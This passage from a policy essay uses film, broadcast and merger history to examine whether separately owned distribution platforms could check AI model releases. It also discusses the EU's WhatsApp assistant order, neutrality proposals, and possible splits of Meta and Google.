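The director Otto Preminger then tested the Code with *The Moon Is Blue* (1953), a comedy in which two men try to seduce a young woman who discusses sex freely but means to wait for marriage. Breen refused it a seal because the Code said seduction was never a proper subject for comedy, and the association's board upheld the refusal. TCM's *The Moon Is Blue* describes how the distributor, United Artists, dropped the clause in Preminger's contract requiring a film that qualified for a seal, left the association and released the film anyway. Some cinema chains cancelled their bookings, but others showed it. Boston and Memphis banned it, and people drove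 to cinemas outside those cities to see it.

The film took in more than $4 million in the United States. Doherty cites trade estimates that it would have made only $1.2 million without the controversy, so the refusal helped sell it. The next year RKO released a Hughes musical, *The French Line*, without a seal and never paid the $25,000 fine. But a seal still mattered enough that Hughes later made the cuts Breen's office wanted.

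### Television, free speech and the end of the Code

*The Decline of the Code* argues that the 1948 ruling contributed directly to the Code's decline by opening the leading cinemas to independent and foreign films without a seal. It also credits television, more liberal attitudes, foreign films and a 1952 Supreme Court decision on free speech. Koppes gives more weight to the industry's loss of its audience. Attendance had halved by the mid-1950s, and foreign films rose from 19% of the features the major companies showed in 1946 to 43% in 1956.

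Doherty's account suggests that the change of ownership had less effect than one might expect. Most cinemas kept refusing uncertified films after the ruling because they wanted to avoid trouble with local censors and still depended on the studios for films. One cinema owner said in 1953 that the studios became reluctant to supply good films to cinemas that had booked foreign ones.

The free-speech decision concerned New York's ban on *The Miracle*, an Italian film that the state's censors considered blasphemous. The Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects films. The ruling limited governments and did not apply to the studios' private Code. But the studios had policed themselves largely to avoid government censorship, and that threat shrank as courts struck down one local ban after another.

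The sale of the cinemas therefore left the studios less able to enforce the Code, and television and the courts gave them less reason to. Five years passed between the ruling and Preminger's release, and the Code survived until 1968, when the association replaced it with age ratings. Separation alone would probably not have ended the Code so soon.

Harrison's Reports also argued that when cinemas had to take every film a studio made, producers needed to be careful on everyone's behalf, but once cinema owners could choose, the producers' own rules could be looser. Likewise, an AI developer's internal rules matter most when nobody further down the distribution chain can refuse the model.

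Separately owned cinemas still refused some films. Doherty found in 2007 that the multiplexes would not book films rated NC-17, a rating that bars children, although most multiplexes no longer had ties to a studio.

### Networks and their stations

The cinema chain that Paramount gave up merged in 1953 with the broadcaster ABC, which had itself been created by an earlier separation. In the 1930s, radio networks sent programmes to local stations around the country, most of which they did not own. NBC ran two such networks, the Red and the Blue. The FCC licensed stations but had no direct power over networks, so under its chain broadcasting rules of 1941 it would refuse a licence to any station that signed certain kinds of contract with a network.

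One rule barred stations from contracting with a company that ran more than one network. The networks challenged the rules and lost in the Supreme Court in 1943. That year, NBC sold its Blue network for $8 million to Edward Noble, who renamed it ABC.

Another rule protected a station's right to reject programmes. NBC had let stations turn down a programme in the public interest, but expected them to be able to show that the replacement served the public better. The FCC thought that a station that had to justify itself to the network had lost control of its own schedule. The new rule let a station reject anything it reasonably believed to be unsuitable. It is still in force and is a rare example of a law that guarantees an outlet's right to refuse.

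Stations seldom use their right to drop network programmes. In its 2003 review of ownership rules, the FCC reported that separately owned stations dropped an average of 9.5 hours of their network's prime-time programmes a year, compared with 6.8 hours for stations the networks owned. That is about 40% more, but both figures are below 1% of the schedule. Stations also drop programmes for ordinary reasons such as local sport, so the gap shows only that separate owners are somewhat freer, and is little evidence of how they judge harmful material.

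Some stations have misused their freedom. In 1955 WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, cut off a network programme about race relations featuring a lawyer from the civil rights group NAACP, and put up a sign blaming cable trouble. Local black residents and the United Church of Christ challenged the station's licence, and a federal court overturned its renewal in 1969.

An outlet separate from the maker can still depend on someone else, such as a regulator. In September 2025 the station owners Nexstar and Sinclair dropped Jimmy Kimmel's talk show from their ABC stations over his comments about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The FCC's chairman had just urged stations to do so and hinted at action against them if they did not. Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover at the time. ABC suspended the show for several days, and both station owners brought it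 back soon after ABC did.

### Who owned the programmes

Television networks bought many of their programmes from film studios and smaller producers, but they often demanded a share of the profits in return for a place in the schedule. Between 1957 and 1968, the proportion of evening programmes that the networks had made or part-owned rose from about two-thirds to more than 95%. In 1970 the FCC's financial interest and syndication rules barred the networks from taking a share of the profits from other companies' programmes and from selling reruns to local stations.

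An independent producer could take a rejected programme to another network. ABC turned down two pilots of *All in the Family*, a comedy about a bigot, before CBS broadcast it in 1971 with a warning to viewers. It became the most popular programme in the country. CBS had apparently judged the risk better than ABC, but the same freedom would let a producer look for the most careless network.

Whether the rules helped independent producers depends on what counts as independent. They reduced the networks' holdings, but they also stopped small producers from raising money and sharing the risk of a flop by selling a network the rerun rights in advance. When a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a revised version of the rules in 1992, Judge Richard Posner noted that small producers had lost ground to the big Hollywood studios while the rules were in force. The FCC repealed most of the rules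 in 1993, and the rest expired in 1995.

After that, the share of programmes that the networks owned rose steeply. By the count of campaigners for independent producers, the main networks owned or part-owned about one in eight of their new prime-time series in 1990 and more than three in four in 2002. Some of the rise came from reclassification. When Disney took over ABC in 1996, the programmes it made for ABC became in-house productions, though the same people still made them. But the incentives did change, because a network that owns a series also earns money from its reruns and so has more reason to keep it on the air.

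Common ownership can also affect what an outlet reports about its owner. In 1998 ABC News dropped an investigation of how its owner, Disney, screened workers at its Florida theme park, including whether it had hired sex offenders. ABC said that the report was not good enough to broadcast and that Disney's ownership had played no part. That may be right, but only people inside the company could know. Users of an AI company's social network or search engine would also struggle to tell whether it was playing down reports of the company's failures.

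### Comcast's promises

When Comcast, the largest American cable company, bought control of NBCUniversal in January 2011, it gained a television network, a film studio and many cable channels. The FCC and the Justice Department allowed the purchase subject to conduct remedies, which restricted Comcast's behaviour for about seven years but left the ownership as it was. Comcast could not treat other companies' channels worse for competing with its own, and it had to offer NBCUniversal's programmes to online competitors on fair terms. It also promised to keep NBC's journalists independent.

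One condition required Comcast to include independent news channels wherever it grouped news channels together in its line-up. In June 2011 the business channel Bloomberg complained that Comcast had placed it far from its competitors, including NBCUniversal's CNBC. Comcast argued that its small clusters of news channels did not count as groups under the condition. FCC staff decided for Bloomberg in May 2012, and the full commission largely upheld the decision in September 2013, more than two years into the conditions' seven-year term.

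The FCC also looked into whether Comcast was properly advertising the cheap broadband service it had promised to sell to people without cable television. Comcast settled in 2012 by paying $800,000, a tiny sum for a company of its size, and offering the service for another year.

Bloomberg won because it could see where its channel was placed, knew the rule and could pay lawyers for two years. Rivals usually help enforce rules against favouritism in this way. No one plays that role for safety promises, because a platform's competitors seldom know how carefully it reviewed its own model, and the people harmed may not know that a promise existed.

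### Time Warner and the end of the Paramount decrees

In 2016 AT&T, which owned the satellite television service DirecTV, agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of HBO, CNN and the Warner Brothers studio. The Justice Department feared that AT&T would charge other television companies more for Time Warner's channels, because if a company refused to pay and lost the channels, some of its viewers would switch to DirecTV. The head of the department's antitrust division, Makan Delrahim, had argued that conditions like those imposed on Comcast made his lawyers act as regulators, and he wanted AT&T to sell part of the business instead.

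Judge Richard Leon allowed AT&T to buy Time Warner without conditions in June 2018, and an appeals court upheld his decision in 2019. Leon doubted the assumptions behind the government's prediction of higher prices, and noted that similar earlier mergers, including Comcast's, had not clearly raised prices. Time Warner's television division had offered other distributors seven years of arbitration over prices, with no blackouts during disputes. Nobody asked the court to decide whether common ownership would make the company more or less careful about what it broadcast.

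President Trump had repeatedly attacked CNN, and AT&T suspected that his hostility had prompted the lawsuit. Judge Leon refused to let AT&T see the Justice Department's communications with the White House, so the suspicion was never tested. A government that can order a company to give up an outlet may have its own views on what the outlet should show. AT&T gave up the business anyway in 2022, when it spun off the former Time Warner to merge with Discovery.

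The Paramount decrees ended in August 2020, when a federal judge in New York granted the Justice Department's request to terminate them. The department argued that multiplexes had replaced single-screen cinemas and that people could now watch films at home. Disney, by then the largest studio, had never been a party to the decrees. The bans on block booking and similar deals lasted two more years. Studios can now buy cinemas subject only to ordinary competition law, and Sony bought the Alamo Drafthouse chain in 2024.

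### Refusing a film and showing it

In December 2014, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea threatened attacks on cinemas that showed *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to kill the country's leader. The largest American chains declined to open the film, and Sony cancelled the release. A few days later about 300 smaller cinemas agreed to take it, Sony also put it online, and no attack followed. Because the studio and the cinemas had separate owners, Sony could not force the big chains to accept a risk to their customers, and the chains' refusal did not prevent other outlets from showing the film.

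App stores and cloud marketplaces can refuse a model, as the big cinema chains refused *The Interview*, or carry one that the AI industry has rejected, as independent cinemas did with a film rejected by its own industry in 1953. A safety seal agreed by the leading AI developers would have the most force if those companies also owned the main search engines, social networks and clouds and kept uncertified models off them. Separately owned platforms would not have to honour the seal unless a law or contract required it, and some would find it profitable not to.

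The effect of a separate platform on safety therefore depends partly on whether its rules are stricter than the developer's. Apple's rules were stricter than xAI's when Apple rejected the Grok app. A platform that offers a model with its developer's safeguards removed has looser rules. A second outlet for films did little harm because people who disliked *The Moon Is Blue* could stay at home, but a cyberattack carried out with a model harms people who never chose to use it.

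## Blocking rival assistants, and neutrality rules against it

A company that owns both an AI assistant and the platform that distributes it can block rival assistants, leaving users who distrust its assistant with no better one to switch to. This is mainly a competition problem, but it matters for safety because switching is the only check that users hold themselves. The threat of switching can also protect users who stay, since a developer that expects to lose users over a fault has more reason to fix it.

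Leaving is a weak check, though. Users notice an assistant that insults them, but many of them liked the flattering version of ChatGPT. Someone who wants fake nudes will switch to an assistant that makes them, and the person in the photo has no say. Most people also stay with whatever comes with the app or phone, which is presumably why Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari. Large customers such as school districts have more power, but Los Angeles could threaten to change search engines only because there were other search engines to choose from.

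### The WhatsApp ban

In May 2022 Meta opened WhatsApp's business interface, which lets a company's computers exchange messages with WhatsApp users, to businesses of all sizes. The AI assistant Luzia joined in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025, according to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026). People could message these assistants as they would any other contact. From November 2024 Meta charged nothing for the assistants' replies.

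On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant on WhatsApp. Two months before the announcement, Reuters had published the internal standards that let Meta's chatbots flirt with children. A parent who had responded by steering a teenager towards ChatGPT on WhatsApp lost that option in January, and could not remove Meta AI either. The teenager could still install ChatGPT's own app, though this was less convenient.

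Italy's competition authority acted first, seeking to suspend the ban for the country's 37 million WhatsApp users, according to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*. It imposed temporary measures on Meta in December 2025. The same month, the European Commission opened an investigation covering the rest of the European Economic Area after complaints from start-ups, including the French company Agentik and the developer of an assistant called Poke, GDN Online reports.

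According to *Reaching tipping point*, an account of the case by the law firm Hausfeld, the Commission warned Meta on 9 February 2026 that it might intervene before the investigation ended, Meta let its rivals back in for a fee on 4 March, and on 15 April the Commission objected to the fee as well. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, called the fee "not economically sustainable" for competitors.

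On 9 June the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms it had offered before 15 October 2025, including free access. Meta must keep them in place until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

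ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" for the business service. Meta has a point, since the order benefits large companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which both ran assistants on WhatsApp. Slaughter and May, the law firm acting for Meta, says the company appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The court can suspend an interim order while it hears a case, as it did in 2001 with an order against the data company IMS Health.

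The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three of Meta's arguments that the Commission rejected: that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. None of these arguments is about safety. Meta also probably did not think the assistants were dangerous, since it was willing to readmit them for a fee. Schrepel criticises the order on price, because the Commission had never before imposed a price of zero in an order of this kind and did not work out what fee would be lawful.

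The order could make WhatsApp a little less safe by discouraging Meta from removing assistants whose safety is doubtful. WhatsApp's ordinary business terms still apply, so Meta could presumably remove an assistant that undressed people in photos. But Meta would have to convince the Commission that safety was not a pretext. If it failed, it would risk a fine of up to 10% of turnover, which is usually far more than it would lose by keeping a doubtful assistant.

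About a month after the WhatsApp order, the Commission also set binding rules for how Google must treat rival AI assistants on Android. This time it acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms.

### When worse service pays

A ban is easy to see, but a company can also push rivals out by answering their requests more slowly or withholding features. Besanson models a company that sells access to its AI model to app makers and also runs an app of its own. It serves its rivals worse than itself if:

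a × m × s_U × [(1 − s_U) + s] > p × r × e / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Share of an app's quality that depends on the service the company supplies | 0.6 |
| m | Profit the company makes on each user of its own app | 1 |
| s_U | Its own app's share of users | 0.3 |
| s | Each rival app's share of users | 0.1 |
| p | Price a rival pays for access | 0.1 |
| r | Probability that a rival buys access | 0.8 |
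| e | Percentage by which r rises when the quality of service rises by 1% | 0.5 |
| q | Quality of the service that rivals receive, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |

The left side is what the company gains when users move to its own app. The right side is the access revenue it loses when poor service drives rivals away. With these values, the left side is 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.05, so degrading rivals' service is profitable. If rivals paid 0.3 for access instead of 0.1, the right side would be 0.15 and degrading their service would no longer be profitable. The values only illustrate the inequality, because in the full model the market shares and the quality of service change with the price.

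The left side has two parts. The company's share grows at a rate of s_U(1 − s_U) as its own app improves, and at a rate of s_U × s as a rival's app gets worse. In the example, improving its own app accounts for 0.126 of the 0.144 and harming a rival for only 0.018, so most of the gap comes from the company serving itself well. The company could comply with a rule of strictly equal service by slowing down its own app, which would help nobody. Besanson therefore recommends tolerating a small gap.

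Worse service can also make rival apps less safe. In Besanson's model, an app maker that receives poor service earns less from working on its app, so it does less of that work. The model concerns general quality, but safeguards are part of the work, and a filter that adds half a second to every answer is an obvious thing to drop when answers are already slow.

The condition also suggests a problem with the WhatsApp order. If rivals pay nothing, p and the right side are both zero, so any profit from the company's own assistant makes degrading theirs worthwhile. Besanson's model covers access to AI models rather than to a messaging service like Meta's, but the incentive is similar. The Commission will need to check how well rival assistants work on WhatsApp as well as whether Meta admits them.

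Besanson shows that a company may do best by treating app makers equally at first, then serving them worse once they would find it expensive to move. Meta did something similar on WhatsApp, opening an interface in 2022 and closing it to rival assistants in 2025, though nothing shows that Meta planned this.

Besanson also applied the model to real companies, using public figures where they existed and guesses elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted gap in service was 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and about 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. Anthropic earned roughly 80% of its revenue from businesses, many of which buy access to its models, so driving them away would cost it more than it could gain through its own chatbot. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because as of April 2026 nobody had systematically measured the actual gaps.

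An auditor could measure them by sending identical requests through a company's own app and through the interface it sells. The comparison would be imperfect because the app usually adds hidden instructions, search tools and stored answers that outsiders don't get. Intentions are even harder to establish. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that the previous version had got worse, and some suspected the company of moving computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a shortage of capacity or a change in users' tasks would look much the same from outside.

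### Neutrality proposals

Ramzanali and Rajan make the most specific legislative proposal. Its central wording comes from the part of the 1934 Communications Act that bars telephone companies from discriminating unreasonably between customers. Under their draft, a model developer could not unjustly favour some customers over similar ones in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. It could not give better treatment to customers it owns or has invested in. It also could not charge customers for switching to another model or use their private business information to compete with them, and it would have to publish its policy on refusing service.

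Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for unlawful activity, foreign adversaries, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but their draft words the misuse exception badly. Under the draft, nothing in the law shall "require" a developer to do certain things, including protecting against malicious or illegal activity. Read literally, this excuses developers from guarding against such activity instead of letting them refuse customers in order to guard against it. Better wording would easily fix this. The gap for customers who are careless but not malicious is harder to fix. For example, a developer that refused to serve a start-up selling a companion chatbot to teenagers with no safeguards would have to argue that the refusal was reasonable.

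Besanson proposes that, once there is evidence of discrimination, four duties should apply to companies that compete with customers who depend on them and cannot easily leave. Besanson prefers such duties to breaking companies up, which would lose the savings from running both businesses together.

| Duty | What the company must do | Room for safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal service | Serve rivals about as well as its own apps and publish speeds and error rates | It may treat customers differently to prevent abuse |
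| Open routing | Record which tools its assistant considered, which it chose and any commercial ties | None specified |
| Fair terms | Offer similar customers fair and equal terms, and not punish those who also use other developers' models | None specified |
| Openness about restricted models | Publish the reason for a restriction, admit everyone with a comparable need and set conditions for wider release | A restriction that meets all these conditions is presumed lawful |

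Both proposals apply mainly to companies that sell access to models. Neither would have stopped Meta's ban, because the assistants it excluded ran on other companies' models and needed only WhatsApp's messaging service from Meta.

### Safety refusals and commercial refusals

The hardest problem for any neutrality rule is that a refusal may be a safety measure, a competitive move or both. Anthropic has provided one example of a refusal for safety and one of a refusal for competitive reasons.

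Windsurf's coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In early May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off Windsurf's direct access to Claude within five days. Some frustrated users moved to competing tools. An Anthropic spokesperson mentioned the need to save capacity for "sustainable partnerships." Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive in a $2.4 billion deal, another start-up bought the rest, and Windsurf's users were later able to choose Claude again.

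Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have prevented the cut-off, and it probably would have, because Anthropic did not claim Windsurf was doing anything dangerous. The case is easy mainly because Kaplan was frank. Under a neutrality rule with a safety exception, a company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to cite security instead. It could say, for example, that a rival might use Claude's answers to train a copy without Claude's safeguards, and that worry might even be sincere. If companies routinely gave security reasons for commercial refusals, regulators would start to discount the real warnings too.

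The restriction on Claude Mythos Preview is much closer to a safety case. Only about a dozen partners got access to the model, which was far better at cybersecurity tasks than Claude Opus 4.7, the model Anthropic sold to everyone. Besanson shows that a company gains more from such a restriction when the withheld model is further ahead and when more customers are excluded. Besanson therefore proposes closer regulatory scrutiny when the gap in ability multiplied by the fraction of customers excluded is above 0.2. For Mythos, the result was between 0.24 and 0.38.

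But Anthropic had explained its reasons, promised a wider release once it had suitable safeguards, and included its competitors Google and Microsoft among the partners. Besanson therefore classed the restriction as a legitimate safety measure, to be reassessed at each release. Including competitors is the best evidence of the three that the restriction was a safety measure, because it gave up part of Anthropic's commercial advantage. The other two are weaker because a company can easily write an explanation whatever its motive, and Anthropic itself decides when a model is safe to release.

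A company could meet all of Besanson's conditions and still profit from a restriction, because none of them limits how the company uses the model. A developer could withhold a powerful model from a software company for good safety reasons while its own engineers used the model to build a competing product. Regulators should at least ask whether the developer has accepted the limits it imposes on others.

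In the Windsurf case, too, Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its stated reasons. It kept selling Claude to other coding tools, so the kind of product Windsurf makes can't have been the problem.

Under Besanson's formula for the public interest, a restriction is worthwhile if open release would do a lot of damage and the restriction would prevent most of it. Usually only the developer has run the tests that could show whether either condition holds. A neutrality regulator would therefore need its own testers, or someone else's, to judge the model's dangers before it could judge whether a refusal was fair.

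### Competition and the pace of releases

Some people concerned about AI safety have the opposite worry, that developers will release models faster if they have more rivals. Microsoft, for example, hurried to launch its Bing chatbot in the hope of winning search users from Google. If neutrality rules make it easier for users to switch, each developer loses more by spending an extra month on tests.

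An invented example shows when this worry is justified. Suppose a month of extra testing would catch a fault that would otherwise cost the developer 3 units of profit in complaints and lawsuits. If users have nowhere else to go, the delay costs only 2, so the developer tests. If users can switch easily, the delay costs 6. The developer still tests for a fault that users would notice, because they could now leave over it, raising its cost to, say, 7. But a fault they can't notice still costs 3, so the developer skips the tests. Easier switching therefore makes developers more careful about faults users notice, such as rude or useless answers, but less careful about those they don't, such as a model's ability to help someone attack a power grid.

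Whether WhatsApp allows rival assistants probably has little effect on the pace of releases. OpenAI and Microsoft were already competing for the same people through their own apps and websites, so a place on WhatsApp adds little competition. Many smaller assistants use other companies' models, so they add more competition between apps than between frontier models.

Access rules can also delay a release. The day before the WhatsApp order, Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for delaying the AI version of Siri in the EU, but the EU rejected that explanation, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Such a delay improves safety only if the company uses the time for testing.

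A neutrality rule preserves users' ability to leave an assistant but does not add any safety review. For example, the Commission's order lets a WhatsApp user in Europe who distrusts Meta AI write to ChatGPT instead, without requiring anyone to examine either assistant.

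## Splitting or walling off the distribution business

A neutrality rule leaves the AI model and the platform under one owner, so nobody outside the company gains the right to refuse a release. Two stronger remedies could change that. Structural separation bars one owner from holding both businesses. Functional separation lets the owner keep both but requires separate management, information and incentives for each. Scholars and campaigners have proposed splitting technology companies for years, nearly always to protect competition. Most of their plans for AI would leave Gemini inside Google Search and Meta AI inside WhatsApp.

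### What the proposals would separate

Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the FTC, made the best-known case for separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). Khan proposed that a dominant platform should not run businesses that compete with the companies depending on it. The ban would cover only platforms that others cannot easily avoid, and those platforms could still enter markets where they do not compete with the companies that depend on them. Meta AI would probably fall under the ban, since it competes on WhatsApp with assistants such as ChatGPT. Grok is a weaker case because few rival chatbots need X to reach people.

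Khan found six reasons why lawmakers and regulators had imposed separations on railways, banks, telephone companies and television networks: to remove conflicts of interest, stop companies from using protected profits to enter new markets, keep essential systems running, encourage variety, limit concentrated power, and make rules easy to enforce. Keeping essential systems running sounds most like safety. When telephone companies asked to sell their spare computing capacity in the early 1970s, the FCC wanted them to keep it for breakdowns, and a second safety review is a backup in the same sense. But Khan concedes that today's platforms are fragile mainly because so many people depend on a few of them. If Amazon's cloud fails, the websites that rely on it fail too, no matter who owns the cloud.

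Banking is a closer parallel. American law keeps banks out of most other businesses, partly because a bank that owned a company might favour it when deciding on loans. Separation protects the bank's judgement of risk. Most of the other separations Khan describes came with a duty to serve everyone on equal terms, but banks can still turn borrowers away. A platform that is supposed to check AI models needs the same freedom to refuse them.

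Plans written for AI mostly concern the cloud. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would separate cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it, and treat the cloud as a utility like electricity. They worry about high prices, national security, inequality and democracy. They come closest to a safety argument when they suggest that market structure may partly cause bias and privacy problems in AI. They also note that a separated platform could still choose its customers, and they see a duty to serve all customers as the remedy. For safety, though, that freedom to choose is the main reason to separate the platform.

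*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) drafts a ban for Congress to enact on competition and national security grounds. A company that rents out computing could not own AI models, AI applications or other software that depends on its cloud, and the separated companies could not share staff or directors. The ban would not cover a company that builds data centres only for itself, and Ramzanali gives Meta as an example.

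The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against concentrated power in the industry, has the broadest list of proposals. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes keeping cloud companies out of the market for models and keeping model developers out of other AI markets. Congress has also considered bills to split technology companies in general. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 would have stopped large platforms from owning businesses that sell through them or give them a conflict of interest. The AMERICA Act of 2023 would have stopped large companies from working on several sides of the online advertising market at once.

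| Proposal | What it would separate | Main reasons | Would it part Gemini from Search, or Meta AI from WhatsApp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Dominant platforms from businesses that compete with their users | Competition, resilience, variety, concentrated power | Probably, where rival assistants depend on the platform |
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Cloud from models and applications | Competition, national security, inequality, democracy | No |
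| *How to Regulate the Cloud* | Cloud from models, AI applications and dependent software | Competition, national security | No |
| AI Now Institute | Several options, including models from other AI markets | Competition | Possibly, if search and messaging count as AI markets |
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Large platforms from businesses that create a conflict of interest | Competition | Possibly, after a decision on each platform |
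| AMERICA Act | Different parts of the advertising business | Competition | No |

None of these proposals justifies separation by the need to review dangerous models. If Google sold its cloud business, as the cloud plans would require, it could still put a new Gemini model into Search without asking anyone. Some recent authors would leave ownership as it is. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want to ban developers from treating customers unfairly.

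### Splitting Meta

Suppose a law required Meta to separate its AI models from its apps. One company would take the models, the researchers and the training computers, and the other would keep WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. The Meta AI chatbot would be hard to assign to either company, because it is little more than a model with an interface, some standing instructions and a memory of earlier conversations.

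Khan suggests deciding whether two things are separate products by asking whether customers want to choose them separately. An American appeals court asked this about Windows and its web browser in the Microsoft antitrust case. People clearly want messaging without Meta AI, so WhatsApp and the Meta AI chatbot are separate products. It is less clear whether a chatbot and the model it runs on are separate products. Users of the coding tool Windsurf choose from more than 20 models, but probably few ChatGPT users think of the model as a part they could replace.

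A simpler test is whether people would still use the service if the model disappeared. They would still use WhatsApp, but not ChatGPT. Under that rule, a developer could keep a chatbot it offers under its own name, but could not own a messaging app, social network, search engine or operating system. OpenAI would not be split, and the app stores would remain the main outside check on ChatGPT. That is a weakness of the rule, but splitting ChatGPT from its model would create a company with only a chat window and one supplier, and it could hardly refuse that supplier's next release.

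After the split, the new apps company could let the model company run Meta AI inside WhatsApp, as Luzia runs its own assistant there. WhatsApp could then remove the chatbot but would see little of how it worked. Or WhatsApp could build its own assistant and license a model for it, as Apple does for Siri. WhatsApp would then write the instructions and test each version, and if it ran the model on its own servers, it could keep the old version until it was satisfied with the new one. This would be a much better check than letting the model company run Meta AI, and the product would carry WhatsApp's name.

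A licence would replace Meta's internal chain of command. It should include terms such as a fixed fee and a right to suspend the model, and it should leave WhatsApp free to use other suppliers, because a platform with no alternative will be slow to refuse a model. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) defends the existing partnerships between platforms and independent developers as an efficient division of labour, in which platforms supply money and computing and developers supply expertise in innovation. Barnett opposes early regulation of these partnerships, but if the argument is right, it also suggests that contracts can achieve much of what ownership does.

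The law would have to let the separated distribution company refuse models that fail a safety test, instead of requiring it to carry every model. The company would also need people who could run such tests. Meta's experts on dangerous capabilities would naturally go with the models, leaving WhatsApp with specialists in spam and abusive posts, so the order for the split should divide those experts between the two companies.

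A separate platform's willingness to refuse a release would depend on who owns it. Companies usually split by giving their shareholders shares in both halves, so the same people own both at first. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and would control a majority in each new company if Meta split this way. In the earlier example, a release earns the developer 5 and costs the platform 2, so anyone with equal stakes in both would want the platform to approve it. To prevent this, big shareholders would have to keep shares in only one of the companies. When the film company RKO split, its settlement with the government required Howard Hughes to give up his shares in either the studio or the cinemas.

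### Splitting Google

Google is harder to divide because Search has used language models to understand queries and rank pages for years. Ordinary searches would get worse if the company could own no models. The law could let it keep models that sort results and require it to license any frontier model that writes answers from another company. That line would need regular revision because small models keep getting better at writing answers. The FCC had to keep revising a similar line when it tried to separate computing from telephone service.

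A split would also have to settle where Google's cloud business goes. If it stayed with Search and Android, the model company would rent computers from its biggest distributor, as OpenAI did from Microsoft. The distributor could then threaten to cut off computing as well as users, but it would also want a large customer to keep growing. If the cloud business went with the models, the model company would own a marketplace for selling models to businesses. Making the cloud business a third company would avoid both problems but complicate the split. The search company would also have to sell Google's shares in Anthropic, or it would own part of a supplier it was supposed to judge.

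A separate search company would no longer have to put a new Gemini model into AI Mode on the day of its release. It might still choose to, because it would compete with ChatGPT for people's questions. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot against OpenAI's advice under similar pressure.

### A distribution unit that the model unit cannot instruct

Under functional separation, Meta would keep all its businesses but run its four apps as a separate unit. The unit's own safety staff would have to approve any model before it reached the apps. Only a board with a majority of independent directors could appoint or dismiss the head of safety. Meta would set the unit's budget for several years at a time, so that it could not cut funding to punish a refusal. Neither the model unit nor Meta's executives could give the safety staff instructions about a release, and the staff would record every conversation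 about releases.

Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, whose price may rise when the company announces a new model, so the unit's staff would need cash bonuses based on the unit's own record, such as how quickly it stopped harmful features. Openreach paid its managers in much this way. Staff rewarded for fewer complaints might make it harder to complain, so someone outside the unit should check the figures used to set bonuses.

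Khan doubts that internal walls work in technology companies. When Google bought the flight-data company ITA in 2011, the Justice Department made it keep the confidential information of rival travel sites away from its own staff. The public does not know whether this worked. About a year after the order expired, Google closed ITA's data service. American competition agencies have often failed to monitor such promises, and Khan would make the platform prove that a separate unit is enough.

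Part of this criticism applies less to safety. A competition wall is meant to stop information from spreading inside a company, which is very hard because information is useful and easy to copy. For safety, the distribution unit should learn everything about the model, and the wall only has to stop commercial pressure. But a ban on instructions may not stop that pressure, because employees who heard Zuckerberg's reported complaints about excessive caution would still know what he wanted.

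Another problem is that courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, expect directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to run it in the parent's interests. The independent directors would need a separate legal duty to users and the public before they could safely turn down a profitable release. Meta would probably also demand the power to overrule them. A reasonable compromise would let Meta's board do so only if it explained its decision in writing and sent a copy to a regulator before the release.

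A walled-off distribution unit would have more information than a separately owned platform and could stop a release, as long as the parent obeyed the rules. But the parent would still own the unit's profits and losses, so the unit would fail the third test of an outside check. It would probably help more at Meta, whose many reviewers all answered to the same management, than at X, whose owner promoted the image function himself.

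### The search case against Google

American courts have recently considered forced sales, though only as a remedy for monopoly. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make it the default. The Justice Department asked him to order the sale of Chrome, and of Android too if milder measures failed. The department also initially wanted Google to sell its shares in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025 because it feared unintended effects. The shares arguably mattered more for safety than the browser did, because they give Google a reason to approve another company's models.

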